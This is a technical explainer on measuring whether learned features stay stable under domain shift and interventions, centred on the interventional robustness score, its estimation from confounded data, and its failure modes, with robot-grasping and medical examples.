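# Measuring whether learned features stay stable across environments and interventions

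## What it means for a learned feature to be stable

A machine-learning model that works on images, text or sound first turns each input into a list of numbers, then makes its predictions from that list. The list is the model's representation of the input, and the function that computes it is the encoder. A feature is one component of the representation, either a single number in the list or a direction in the space of the model's internal activations. Features are learned in training rather than chosen by hand, and one that seemed to track the shape of an object in the training images may turn out to have tracked its colour. Measuring a feature's stability involves changing something, either on purpose or by collecting data in a new place, and then checking whether the feature keeps its value and its meaning.

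Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, give the example of a robot that needs to know an object's shape and position to grasp it, but not its colour. To point at everything red, the same robot needs colour and position. Shape, position and colour are factors, meaning properties of the world that help generate the data. A nuisance factor is one that a given feature or task should ignore, so colour is a nuisance for grasping but not for pointing at red objects. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, also identify nuisance factors by their relevance to the task. In their example, shadows are a nuisance for someone describing fruit in photographs.

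An environment, or domain, is a setting in which data are collected, with its own probability distribution. If the robot trains in one warehouse and then moves to another with different lamps and a different mix of objects, the distribution of its images changes, which is called a domain shift. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) describes a model that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic damage, and whose performance differed a lot between 11 clinics in Thailand where it was used. The suspected causes included room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops.

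Current robots also have this problem, though not under every kind of change. Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) report in *RoboPRO* that policies (the trained programs that choose a robot's movements) can score almost perfectly on standard tests but do much worse after even modest changes in lighting, camera position or object identity. Yet in *RoboLab* (2026), policies kept 90–100% success on two basic tasks when shadow, colour temperature and brightness changed. In *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), policies succeeded much less often on tasks they could normally do when the shape or texture of objects changed. A claim of stability therefore has to name the factor that varies. These success rates also don't directly measure whether features are stable, since a policy can fail even when its features are steady, or succeed because its later stages don't use the feature that changed.

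### The chain from the world to the feature

Suter and colleagues describe the data as the product of a causal chain. It starts with a confounder, a common cause that makes two factors occur together although neither affects the other. In the robot's case the confounder is the 3D printer that made the objects, which can print certain shapes only in certain colours. The printer determines the factors, the factors produce the observation (a camera image), and the encoder turns the observation into the representation. In symbols:

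confounder C → factors G → observation X → representation Z

This definition requires that the factors do not cause one another. Repainting a cube does not change its shape, so a shape feature should stay the same even if most cubes in the data are red. In many settings, however, one factor does cause another. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) gives the example of insulin, which affects blood glucose. A glucose feature should therefore respond when someone changes the insulin level.

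A new environment means that some step in the chain has changed. The second warehouse may buy from different printers, which changes how shape and colour go together, or have different lamps, which changes how a given object looks on camera. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) states the general principle that when a distribution changes between domains, at least one causal mechanism behind it has changed. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) places domain shifts halfway between passive observation and experiment, because something has intervened but the analyst does not know on what.

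### Finding a red object and painting one red

An intervention, written do(colour = red), sets a factor to a chosen value from outside, whereas conditioning selects the cases where the factor already has that value. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the difference with umbrellas. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop the rain.

Suppose the printer makes equal numbers of cubes and balls, and prints 90% of the cubes red and 90% of the balls blue. A feature that reads shape perfectly has the value 1 for a cube and 0 for a ball. If an analyst sorts the recorded images by colour, the feature averages 0.9 among red objects and 0.1 among blue ones, so colour appears to affect it. But painting every object red gives an average of 0.5, and so does painting every object blue, because paint does not change shape. The gap of 0.8 comes entirely from how the printer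 matched colours to shapes. If the printer had chosen colours without regard to shape, sorting and painting would have given the same averages. Suter and colleagues prove that the two methods agree whenever there is no confounding.

The opposite mistake is worse in practice. A feature that depends only on colour predicts the shape correctly 90% of the time in the recorded images, but only 50% of the time once someone paints the objects at random. Sreekumar and Boddeti built a case like this with two binary factors, A and B, where B copied A in ordinary data. They trained a small network on 40,000 examples, of which only 400 came from interventions that set B independently. A classifier predicting A from the feature meant to represent it was 99.97% accurate on ordinary data and 58.56% accurate on interventional data. Always guessing A's more common value would have done about as well on the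 interventional data, since A took that value 60% of the time. The network had relied on B, which was easier to read from the input. Giving the interventional examples more weight in training raised accuracy on interventional data to 68.65% but lowered it on ordinary data to 93.24%.

Both confounding and selection can create such links, as Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) point out in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and horror films get that many only when they are excellent, then genre and rating will be correlated in the dataset even if they are not among all films.

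The mutual information between two variables is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, measured in bits. Seeing a fair coin land removes 1 bit of uncertainty about an accurate record of the toss, so the toss and the record share 1 bit. In the printer's output, there is also 1 bit of uncertainty about an unseen object's shape. Learning the object's colour reduces that to about 0.47 bits, so shape and colour share about 0.53 bits.

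Even a perfect shape feature therefore carries 0.53 bits about colour. Almudévar and Ortega give the example of a feature that encodes only a banana's shape but is still evidence that the banana is yellow. They propose measuring how much a feature adds about the other factors once the factor it encodes is known. For the robot, the condition is I(Z; colour | shape) = 0, where I is mutual information. The shape feature satisfies it. The colour feature does not, because it still separates red from blue among cubes alone.

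### Four questions that share a name

A feature can be called stable if it doesn't change when someone changes a nuisance factor. The strictest version of this is counterfactual invariance, defined by Veitch and colleagues. Let X(z) be the input that would have appeared if the nuisance had taken the value z and all else had stayed fixed. A function f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′. This condition applies to each individual input, so it is stronger than a condition on averages. For example, suppose a feature is 1 for red cubes and blue balls and 0 for blue cubes and red balls. With equal numbers of cubes and balls, it averages 0.5 whether someone paints everything red or everything blue, yet switching between the two changes its value for every object. If colours are assigned at random, the feature is even statistically independent of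 colour. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows more generally that counterfactual invariance implies certain independences in the data, but that those independences put no bound on how far a feature is from counterfactual invariance. The interventional robustness score of Suter and colleagues measures how much a feature changes when nuisance factors change, in the worst case over nuisance settings.

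A feature can be called stable if its distribution is the same in different environments. To check this, an analyst collects the feature's values in two environments and compares them, without intervening in either. A difference often doesn't mean that the feature is faulty. Suppose the robot has to recognize cubes, and a feature is 1 for every cube and 0 for every other object. If 50% of the objects in the first warehouse are cubes and 90% in the second, the feature's average rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but a classifier that reads it makes no mistakes in either warehouse. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes et al., 2020) observes that the output distribution of a perfect labelling function always differs between environments when the label's base rate does.

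Forcing the distributions to agree would cause classification errors. A classifier that uses a feature with the same distribution in both warehouses must answer "cube" equally often in both. The true rates are 50% and 90%, so its two error rates must add up to at least 40 percentage points. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a lower bound of this kind for any two environments whose label rates differ by more than their feature distributions do. They also note that a constant feature has the same distribution everywhere and is useless. A robot policy can likewise look stable because it performs poorly. In *LIBERO-MAX*, the near-zero drops in success rate cluster in categories where the policies already succeeded less than 20% of the time, so their success rates had little room to fall.

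A feature can have the same distribution in two environments but a different relation to the label. Zhao and colleagues construct an example in which inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 in the first environment and between 1 and 2 in the second. The encoder adds 1 to inputs from the first and subtracts 1 from inputs from the second, so the feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both. But the label is 1 for feature values above 0.5 in the first environment and for values below 0.5 in the second. Any classifier that uses only this feature is therefore right in one environment on exactly the feature values it gets wrong in the other, and its two error rates sum to 1.

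"Relation to the label" also has two directions: the distribution of the feature within each class, and the chance of each class given the feature. The exact feature is stable in both directions, but colour may be stable in only one. Suppose both warehouses use the same printer, so 90% of cubes are red and 90% of balls are blue in each. The distribution of colour within each class is then the same, but the chance that a red object is a cube rises from 90% in the first warehouse to about 99% in the second, and the chance that a blue object is a cube rises from 10% to 50%. A classifier that learned "blue means ball" in the first warehouse is correct for only about half of the blue objects in the second.

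An informative feature cannot keep both its overall distribution and its distribution within each class when the base rate changes. Luo and Ren (2024) prove this for any number of classes in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, provided that no class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others. With two classes, cubes and balls, the overall distribution of a feature Z is p · P(Z | cube) + (1 − p) · P(Z | ball), where p is the share of cubes. If p changes while the two class distributions stay fixed, the overall distribution changes unless the class distributions are identical, in which case the feature carries no information about shape.

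A feature can be steady and predictive but still mix two true factors instead of matching one. Identifiability is the property that a learning method must recover the true factors up to a stated class of harmless transformations. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) writes the observation as x = g(z), where z lists the true factors. An encoder f identifies the factors if f(g(z)) = h(z) for some h in the permitted class. The paper's example is a circuit with temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. The representation (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V) recovers all four if the class permits reordering and rescaling. A representation in which each feature is a weighted sum of all four does not. It would count as identifying the factors only under a looser class, such as one that permits any invertible linear mixture.

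What counts as a factor is partly a matter of choice. Voltage equals current times resistance, so a feature for voltage is redundant in one sense and correct in another, and Joshi and colleagues argue that only the task can determine the right level of description. One factor may also need several features, as when an angle is encoded as its sine and cosine, an example Suter and colleagues mention. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, therefore distinguish recovering single factors from recovering whole blocks of factors, which is weaker but often more realistic. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, treat features as measuring instruments, and say that a feature exclusively measures a factor when no other true factor causes the feature.

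The table shows the answers to the four questions for four features in two warehouses that differ only in their share of cubes (50% and 90%). "Relation to the label" here means the chance that an object is a cube, given the feature's value.

| Feature | Moves when someone repaints the object? | Distribution differs? | Relation to the label differs? | Matches one factor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (cube 1, ball 0) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
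| Colour (red 1, blue 0) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A constant | No | No | Yes | No |
| Shape plus distance, with distance between 0 and 1 | No | Yes | No | No |

### Which question to ask, and with what data

Someone who wants a grasping robot to disregard colour should measure how much its learned features change when an object's colour is changed. This requires labelled factors, either from a record of the shape, colour and position behind each image or from a simulator that lets the experimenter set them. *RoboPRO* uses a simulator to change surfaces and objects while keeping the layout and goal fixed.

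A hospital that wants to know whether a model will work at a new clinic rarely has such records. It usually knows which clinic each photograph came from, so its environments are labelled. It can then compare feature distributions across clinics, which is an easy way to detect a change but cannot distinguish a harmless shift in base rate from a broken feature. If the hospital also has diagnoses, it can test the feature's relation to the label.

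The direction of that test depends on what causes what. Wang and Veitch derive the condition that a feature unaffected by nuisances must meet when only the confounding changes between environments. If the label causes the input, as when retinal disease changes how a photograph looks, the feature should have the same distribution within each class across environments. If a model predicts disease from a mixture of its causes and effects, and patient demographics confound them, the probability of the label given the feature should stay the same. If a model predicts whether readers will find a product review helpful, and the reviewer's cheerfulness is the nuisance, the feature's overall distribution should stay the same. Training a model to meet the wrong condition can make it more dependent on the nuisance. Meeting the right condition is necessary but not sufficient, as in the example of the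 repainted cubes and balls.

To interpret or control a model through its features, those features need to match true factors, and testing this directly requires the factors' true values. For a language model, nobody has a full list of the factors behind a text. Researchers with access to the model's activations can still label one property at a time and check whether a feature follows it across different kinds of text. They can also intervene by setting the feature to a chosen value and observing how the output changes.

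## Defining a score for robustness to interventions

Suter and colleagues define the interventional robustness score (IRS) by first stating what kind of process must have produced the data, then measuring how features respond to interventions on that process.

### The disentangled causal process

Earlier definitions of disentanglement described the representation, in which each feature should follow one factor and ignore the others. Suter and colleagues also apply the word to causal processes like the printer's, in which factors may share confounders but do not cause one another. With k factors, the equations are:

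C = U₀

Gᵢ = fᵢ(Cᵢ, Uᵢ), for i = 1, …, k

X = g(G₁, …, Gₖ, Uₓ)

Cᵢ stands for the confounders that affect factor i, and the U terms are independent noise. For the robot's objects, C describes the printer, the f for colour is how the printer sets the colour, and g is the physics of the light and camera. C can also include the label that a model will later predict, or the environment the data came from. *C-Disentanglement* (2023) credits Suter and colleagues with the first rigorous definition of this kind.

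In these equations, g does not depend on how common each factor value is, so a red cube looks the same in a warehouse full of cubes as in one with few. The confounder affects the image only through the factors, so someone who knows all of an object's factors learns nothing more about its image from knowing which printer made it. Because shape and colour are correlated in the printer's output, a test that required features to be statistically independent would wrongly reject a pair of features that captured shape and colour perfectly.

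For measurement, the most useful consequence is that recorded data can show what an intervention would do. Because no factor causes another, the analyst can compare images that share the same values of the other factors, then average over how common those values are in the whole dataset:

P(X | do(Gᵢ = a)) = Σ over b of P(X | Gᵢ = a, others = b) · P(others = b)

For example, the feature z = s + 0.2c depends mostly on the shape s, which is 1 for cubes and 0 for balls, and slightly on the colour c, which is 1 for red and 0 for blue. In the printer's output, 90% of cubes are red, so the feature averages 1.18 among recorded cubes. But half of all objects are red, so the adjusted average is 1.10, which is what the robot would get if someone turned every object into a cube without changing its colour.

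### From one intervention to a score

Let T be the target factors, which a feature should follow, and let N be the nuisance factors. For grasping, T contains shape and position, and N contains colour. Z can be a single feature or a group of features, since it sometimes takes several to represent one factor.

The score is built up from a single comparison. Set the shape to "cube", let colours vary as they usually do, and take the feature's mean. Then set the shape to "cube" and the colour to red, and take the mean again. Suter and colleagues call the distance between the two means the post-interventional disagreement (PIDA):

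PIDA(t, n) = d( E[Z | do(T = t)], E[Z | do(T = t, N = n)] )

E is the mean, and d is a distance, such as the absolute difference for a single feature. We compute both means under interventions because, if we used ordinary conditioning, we would count the printer's habits as an effect of colour.

The next step is to take the largest disagreement over all nuisance values:

MPIDA(t) = maximum over n of PIDA(t, n)

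An average could hide one harmful colour among many harmless ones. The maximum counts a colour that appears in one image out of a million as much as any other, which makes sense if the robot may later work in a place where that colour is everywhere.

The maximum still belongs to one target value, and it may be different for cubes and balls. Averaging it over the target values, weighted by how often each occurs, gives the expected maximum:

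EMPIDA(T, N) = average over t of MPIDA(t)

So the score takes the worst case over nuisances but the typical case over targets.

EMPIDA is in the units of the feature, and multiplying the feature by ten multiplies it by ten as well. To make features comparable, Suter and colleagues divide by the same quantity with no factor fixed and every factor varied:

IRS(T, N) = 1 − EMPIDA(T, N) / EMPIDA(∅, all factors)

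The denominator is the largest distance between the feature's overall mean and its mean at any single combination of factor values. The score is 1 if the nuisances never move the feature's mean, and 0 if the distance they move it, averaged over the targets, equals the denominator. Suter and colleagues liken the score to R², the share of a variable's variance that a regression explains, except that it uses worst-case deviations instead of variance.

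### Disentanglement and domain shift as special cases

To find out how well a single feature isolates a single factor, put that factor in T and all the others in N. If nothing else affects the image, setting every factor produces exactly one image, so the second mean in PIDA is simply the feature's value for that image. The analyst computes the score with each factor in turn as the target and keeps the highest:

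D = maximum over i of IRS({i}, all factors except i)

The factor with the highest score then counts as the one that the feature mainly follows.

Here are the values of z = s + 0.2c in a dataset that contains each pair of shape and colour once:

| | Blue | Red | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cube | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

When shape is fixed and colour changes, the feature is 0.1 from its row mean for both balls and cubes. When nothing is fixed, the furthest values, 0 and 1.2, are both 0.6 from the overall mean. The score for shape is therefore 1 − 0.1/0.6 = 0.83. When colour is fixed and shape changes, the feature is 0.5 from its column mean, so the score for colour is 1 − 0.5/0.6 = 0.17. The disentanglement score is 0.83, and the rule correctly selects shape.

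Varying all the nuisances at once matters because small effects can add up. Suppose there are five independent nuisances, each present half the time, and a feature equals the shape plus 0.1 for each nuisance present. The score is 0.93 when one nuisance varies and the other four are averaged over, but 0.67 when all five vary together. Suter and colleagues argue that scores which compare one feature with one factor at a time miss such cumulative effects.

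For robustness to domain shift, the roles are reversed. The environment S becomes the only nuisance, and all the other factors are targets:

IRS(all factors except S, {S})

Suppose brighter lamps in the second warehouse add 0.3 to the feature, so that z = s + 0.2c + 0.3w, where w is 0 in the first warehouse and 1 in the second. If each of the eight combinations of shape, colour and warehouse appears once, then with shape and colour fixed, the feature is 0.15 from its mean in either warehouse. With nothing fixed, it can be up to 0.75 from its mean, so the score is 1 − 0.15/0.75 = 0.80. If the warehouses differed only in their share of cubes, the score would be 1. This version of the score therefore separates a change in how objects look from a change in how common they are, which a comparison of distributions does not do.

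*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) distinguishes tests that fix one factor and vary the others from tests that change one factor and fix the others. It treats the two as equivalent when the factors are independent and unconfounded, and it classes the IRS as a test that changes one factor. That classification fits the domain-shift case, but the disentanglement case fixes one factor and varies the rest.

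### A feature that fails against one background

Suppose the robot's objects appear against 100 equally likely background patterns, with equal numbers of cubes and balls against each. A feature equals the shape s against 99 of the patterns, but it flips against the remaining one, giving 0 for cubes and 1 for balls. The mutual information between the feature and the shape is 0.92 bits, out of a possible 1. The mutual information between the feature and the background is zero, because the feature is equally often 0 and 1 against every pattern.

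With the shape fixed at "ball", the feature's mean is 0.01. Against the bad pattern the feature is 1, which is 0.99 from that mean, and the distance is the same for cubes. With nothing fixed, the mean is 0.5 and the feature is never more than 0.5 from it. The score for shape is therefore 1 − 0.99/0.5 = −0.98.

A low score is justified here because the robot will mistake every cube for a ball and every ball for a cube if the floor of the second warehouse has the bad pattern. A measure based on variance would not detect this problem, since shape explains 96% of the variance of both this feature and s + 0.2c, which never confuses a cube with a ball.

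The score can fall below zero, although Suter and colleagues describe 0 as no robustness and *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) gives its range as 0 to 1. This happens because the numerator and denominator are distances from different means. The mean for balls is close to one end of the feature's range, so a jump to the other end covers almost the whole range. The overall mean is in the middle, so either end is only about half the range away. For a single feature, the numerator can't exceed the full range and the denominator can't be less than half of it, so the score can't fall below −1.

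The negative value also causes the rule for choosing the best factor to choose the wrong one. With the background fixed, the feature takes the values 0 and 1 around a mean of 0.5, so its score is 1 − 0.5/0.5 = 0. Since 0 is higher than −0.98, the rule selects the background as the factor the feature follows, although the feature carries no information about the background.

Nor does the score fall steadily as the feature gets worse. The table shows what happens when the feature flips against more of the 100 patterns:

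| Patterns with a flip | Information about shape (bits) | Score with shape fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 | −0.98 |
| 10 | 0.53 | −0.80 |
| 30 | 0.12 | −0.40 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A single bad pattern lowers the score from its highest value almost to its lowest. After that, the score rises as the feature loses its remaining information about shape, because the mean for balls moves towards the middle and the worst jump gets shorter. Negative scores should therefore not be used to rank features.

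One repair would be to use the feature's full range (its highest value minus its lowest) in both the numerator and the denominator. The scores of s + 0.2c would stay at 0.83 and 0.17, and the flipping feature would get 0 for both factors, so the score would at least not favor either one. With the original formula, looking at the scores for every factor is safer than looking at the best one alone. Suter and colleagues plot the full table of features against factors and recommend using the IRS alongside information-based scores.

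### When factors cause each other, or never separate

The adjustment formula fails if one factor causes another. For example, insulin lowers blood glucose. Suppose insulin is high half the time, and glucose is high in 20% of cases when insulin is high and in 80% when it is low. A perfect glucose feature is 1 when glucose is high and 0 otherwise. Raising everyone's insulin would lower the feature's mean to 0.2, but the formula gives 0.5 because it averages over glucose levels as if insulin had no effect on them.

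Real experiments would give the correct means, but the score's meaning would then depend on the choice of targets. The glucose feature scores 1 when glucose is the target and insulin is the nuisance. If the target is instead the patient's age, and we assume age has no effect on glucose, the same feature scores only 0.4 because it changes when insulin does. The feature is still correct, since the glucose itself changed. Sreekumar and Boddeti allow factors to cause one another and require independence between features only in data where someone has intervened. For linear models, they derive what share of the training data must be interventional for this requirement to reduce errors on new interventional data.

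Complete confounding can also make the IRS misleading. In *On Causally Disentangled Representations*, Reddy, Godfrey L and Balasubramanian (2021) made 432 images in which all cylinders were red, all cones green and all cubes blue. They trained four kinds of variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. All four had an IRS of 0.99. But when the researchers varied the features of one of these models and looked at the rebuilt images, the same features controlled both shape and colour. All four models scored 0 on the researchers' own measure of whether a model encodes different factors in different features.

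Reddy and colleagues conclude that the IRS may be unsuitable for detecting this kind of mixing, but the problem is partly in the data. By definition, the score compares a blue cube with a green one, and the dataset has no green cubes. In these images, fixing the shape also fixes the colour, so the estimated score will be close to 1 whether the feature follows shape or colour. Someone with a simulator could render green cubes and get a meaningful score.

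### Constant features and hidden movement

A constant feature has no score, because its numerator and denominator are both zero. A feature that barely changes can still have a perfect score. For example, 0.001 × s scores 1 for shape, just as s does. When Suter and colleagues average the scores across a representation, they weight each feature by its denominator, so features that barely change get little weight. But the average then depends on units, since multiplying a feature by ten gives it ten times the weight.

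Averaging over the targets can hide a rare event that the maximum over nuisances would have detected. Consider a feature that is 1 for cubes against one of the 100 backgrounds and 0 in the other 199 combinations of shape and background. With the background fixed, shape changes the feature only against that one background, and averaging over backgrounds reduces this change to 0.005. The denominator is 0.995, so the feature gets a score of 0.995 for background, even though it is almost always 0 and still depends on shape against the only background where it changes.

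PIDA compares means, so it does not detect changes in a feature that cancel out on average. For example, the earlier feature that is 1 for red cubes and blue balls changes whenever someone repaints an object. But if the objects also differ in size, and an analyst fixes size, varies colour and averages over shape, the feature gets a perfect score of 1. The score drops to 0 when shape is the target and the other factors are nuisances, which reveals the change. A score of 1 guarantees that a feature never changes with the nuisances only if the targets and nuisances together include everything that affects the image.

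The means also depend on how common each nuisance value is in the data. If 90% of objects are blue, whatever their shape, the feature s + 0.2c scores 0.74 for shape instead of 0.83. The function is unchanged, but the mean for each shape has moved towards the blue objects, so the red ones are further from it. Scores from datasets with different mixes of colours are therefore not directly comparable, which is awkward for a measure of robustness to changes of environment.

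### Robust but not useful

Almudévar and Ortega interpret a score of 1 to mean that a feature changes if and only if someone intervenes on its factor. The "only if" part holds when the targets and nuisances cover everything, but the "if" part can still fail. A feature that is 1 for cubes and 0 for balls and cones has a perfect score for shape, even though replacing a ball with a cone leaves it unchanged. A representation can also consist of ten copies of the same shape feature, all with perfect scores, and contain nothing about colour. *C-Disentanglement* treats this kind of robustness as necessary for causal disentanglement, which leaves open whether a robust representation is a good one.

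Reddy and colleagues found this gap in trained models. On their set of 432 images, one autoencoder reached an IRS of 0.99 after only 10 passes through the data, when its reconstructed images were still poor. The score was the same once the images were good. They also made CANDLE, a set of 12,546 images of simple objects against realistic scenes. The models reconstructed the scenes well but kept little or no information about the objects. One of those models still had an IRS of 0.88, although it would not help a robot pick up the objects.

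Someone choosing features for a task therefore also needs to measure their predictive power. Suter and colleagues suggest setting a minimum robustness score and choosing the set of features that best predicts the label among those that reach it.

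## Estimating the interventional score from data

The interventional robustness score (IRS) is defined in terms of interventions, but an analyst often has only recorded images. Suter and colleagues show how to estimate it from recordings that list the factors behind each image, provided that no factor causes another. The procedure is:

1. Choose the target factors and the nuisance factors, and sort any continuous factor, such as position or angle, into bins.
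2. Run the encoder on every example and store the feature's values. (A variational autoencoder gives a distribution for each feature, and the procedure uses its mean.)
3. Count how often each combination of factor values occurs.
4. Group the examples by their target values.
5. Split each group into subgroups by their nuisance values.
6. Compute a weighted mean of the feature for every group and subgroup.
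7. In each group, keep the largest distance between the group's mean and the mean of any of its subgroups.
8. Average these distances over the groups, in proportion to the number of examples in each.
9. Repeat steps 4 to 8 with no targets and with every factor as a nuisance. Divide the first result by the second and subtract the ratio from 1.

The running time grows linearly with the number of examples. A program can use hash tables, which find a stored entry without searching through the others, to count the combinations in one pass through the data and form the groups and subgroups in two more. Each example belongs to one group and one subgroup, so it enters only two sums, however many groups there are.

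The number of examples needed grows much faster, because it depends on the number of combinations to cover. Five factors with ten values each have 100,000 combinations, and ten such factors have 10 billion. Suter and colleagues say the estimate usually works well with one to three target factors and one to three nuisance factors.

### Correcting for confounding

Suppose the 3D printer has made 100 objects, and the feature is again z = s + 0.2c.

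| | Blue (c = 0) | Red (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ball (s = 0) | 40 | 10 |
| Cube (s = 1) | 10 | 40 |

The plain mean of the feature among balls is (40 × 0 + 10 × 0.2)/50 = 0.04. But half of all objects are red, so if someone turned every object into a ball without repainting it, the mean would be 0.10. The weights in step 6 correct for this difference.

To derive them, let t and n be the target and nuisance values, and let r be the values of all the remaining factors. In these terms, the adjustment formula is:

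E[Z | do(T = t, N = n)] = Σ over r of P(r) · (mean of Z among examples with t, n and r)

If the dataset has M examples, then M · P(t, n, r) of them have a given combination. The mean for that combination is the sum of their feature values divided by this number. Each example i in the subgroup therefore contributes its feature value multiplied by the weight

wᵢ = P(rᵢ) / (M · P(t, n, rᵢ)) = 1 / (M · P(t, n | rᵢ))

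An example gets less weight if its target and nuisance values often occur together with its remaining values. A group mean does not fix any nuisance value, so its weights omit n, and the nuisances count among the remaining factors.

For the balls, colour is the remaining factor. Each blue ball gets a weight of 0.5/40 = 0.0125 and each red ball gets 0.5/10 = 0.05, so the 40 blue balls together count as much as the 10 red ones. The weighted mean is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, which is the correct value. The same calculation for the cubes gives 1.10, whereas their unweighted mean is 1.16.

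These differences affect the score. With the weights, the feature scores 0.83 for shape and 0.17 for colour, the same as in the dataset with one example of each combination. With plain means, it would score 0.73 for shape and −0.33 for colour.

### Combinations that never occur

Now suppose the printer can't make red balls, and the counts are 50 blue balls, 10 blue cubes and 40 red cubes. Red objects are 40% of the data, so the interventional mean for balls is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × v, where v is the feature's value for a red ball, which the data can't supply. If the feature is s + 0.2c, then v is 0.2 and the mean is 0.08. But another feature might match it on every recorded image and give red balls the same value as red cubes, so that v is 1.2 and the mean is 0.48. No choice of weights can distinguish the two features, because their recorded values are identical.

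The procedure still returns a number. Step 7 compares only subgroups that exist, and the balls have just one, so the largest distance for balls is zero. Both features score 0.90 for shape, although their true scores are 0.81 and 0.32. Reddy and colleagues had the same problem with their images of red cylinders, green cones and blue cubes. One warning sign is that the weights for balls add up to 0.6 instead of 1.

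Rare combinations also cause trouble. If one of the 50 balls were red, that image would get 41% of the weight in the mean for balls. An analyst should therefore look at the table of counts before the score. If the data are confounded, the table should also include the factors that are neither targets nor nuisances, because the adjustment formula averages over them too.

### Bins and noise

Using fewer bins makes it easier to cover every combination, but hides changes in the feature within each bin. For example, suppose the nuisance is brightness b, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the feature is s + 0.2b. The true score for shape is 0.83. With plenty of images, ten brightness bins give 0.85, two bins give 0.91, and a single bin gives a perfect 1.

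Using more bins leaves fewer images in each, which matters if the images are noisy. Suppose a feature equals the shape plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the nuisance is one of 100 backgrounds. The background has no effect, so the true score is 1. But with one image per combination, the largest of the 100 distances will be about 0.27 by chance, and the score will be near 0.65. With 100 images per combination, it will be near 0.95. Suter and colleagues note that taking the maximum is fairly safe against outliers because it compares means rather than single images, but that small samples need special care. If outliers are likely, they suggest replacing the mean with a more robust estimate.

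Coarse bins make a feature look more robust than it is, and noisy means usually make it look less robust. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2020) lists the bin size and the distance function among the settings that users of intervention-based scores have to choose. It also notes that these scores have the advantage of assuming nothing about the shape of the relation between a factor and a feature. Anyone reporting an IRS should state the bins and ideally show how the score changes with them.

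*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* tested how repeatable the scores are by computing each one twice. With 10,000 examples, the two runs ranked models similarly, and with 100 they agreed noticeably less. The IRS was among the scores that needed the fewest examples. But a ranking can be repeatable even when the scores are inaccurate. In one of the study's image sets, 10,000 examples are less than 1% of the possible combinations, so the sample can easily miss a feature's worst case.

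Yao and colleagues propose an alternative score, T-MEX, that doesn't take a maximum over subgroups. It tests whether each feature is statistically independent of each factor given all the other factors, then counts the results that differ from the expected pattern. T-MEX allows the factors to cause one another, but it only records whether a dependence was detected, so a tiny detected dependence counts as much as a large one.

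### Choosing the data

The easiest data to use are image sets that contain every combination of factor values exactly once. In dSprites, a set of simple two-dimensional shapes, the factors are shape, scale, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. Shapes3D shows an object in a room, with factors such as the object's size and the colour of the walls. Neither dataset has confounding or noise. All the weights are equal, and each subgroup for the disentanglement score is a single image, so the analyst only has to find the image whose feature value is furthest from its group's mean.

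*On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) introduced MPI3D, which has the same crossed design but includes photographs of a real robot arm holding objects. *Function Contrastive Learning of Transferable Meta-Representations* (2020) describes the set as varying six object colours, six shapes, two sizes, three camera heights, three background colours, and 40 positions for each of two joints, which makes 1,036,800 images. Two simulated versions, one realistic and one toy-like, are the same size.

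When a dataset has both real and simulated versions, researchers can check whether a score obtained in simulation holds for a real camera. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) tested this with the FactorVAE score, which measures how well the feature that varies least identifies the factor that was held fixed. When the paper's own method was trained on realistic simulated images, it scored 0.95 on those images but 0.49 on the photographs. When it was trained on the photographs, it scored 0.96 on them but 0.56 on the simulated images. A high score on rendered images is therefore weak evidence about photographs, even when the scene is the same.

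An analyst can also add confounding to a crossed set by drawing some combinations more often than others. Almudévar and Ortega did this with dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, linking one, two or three pairs of factors, or one factor with all the rest. They used the same encoders throughout, so a reliable score should have kept the same relation to the encoders' performance. Sampling this way would also be a good test of the weights above. If each factor keeps its own frequencies and no combination disappears, the IRS should barely change.

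Crossed sets are limited to a few factors. Simulators can handle more and can produce missing combinations on request. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos in 24 scenes, which include falling objects, robots and traffic. The scenes have between 3 and 129 underlying variables. Users can change the causal structure to satisfy or violate a learning method's assumptions.

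Covering every combination of so many variables is impossible, since even 100 binary variables have about 10³⁰ combinations. Many of the variables follow from others through physical laws, so the adjustment formula doesn't apply to them. An analyst would have to limit the score to variables the simulator samples independently, or run the interventions in the simulator and use the results directly. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their images lack natural noise such as variation between sensors.

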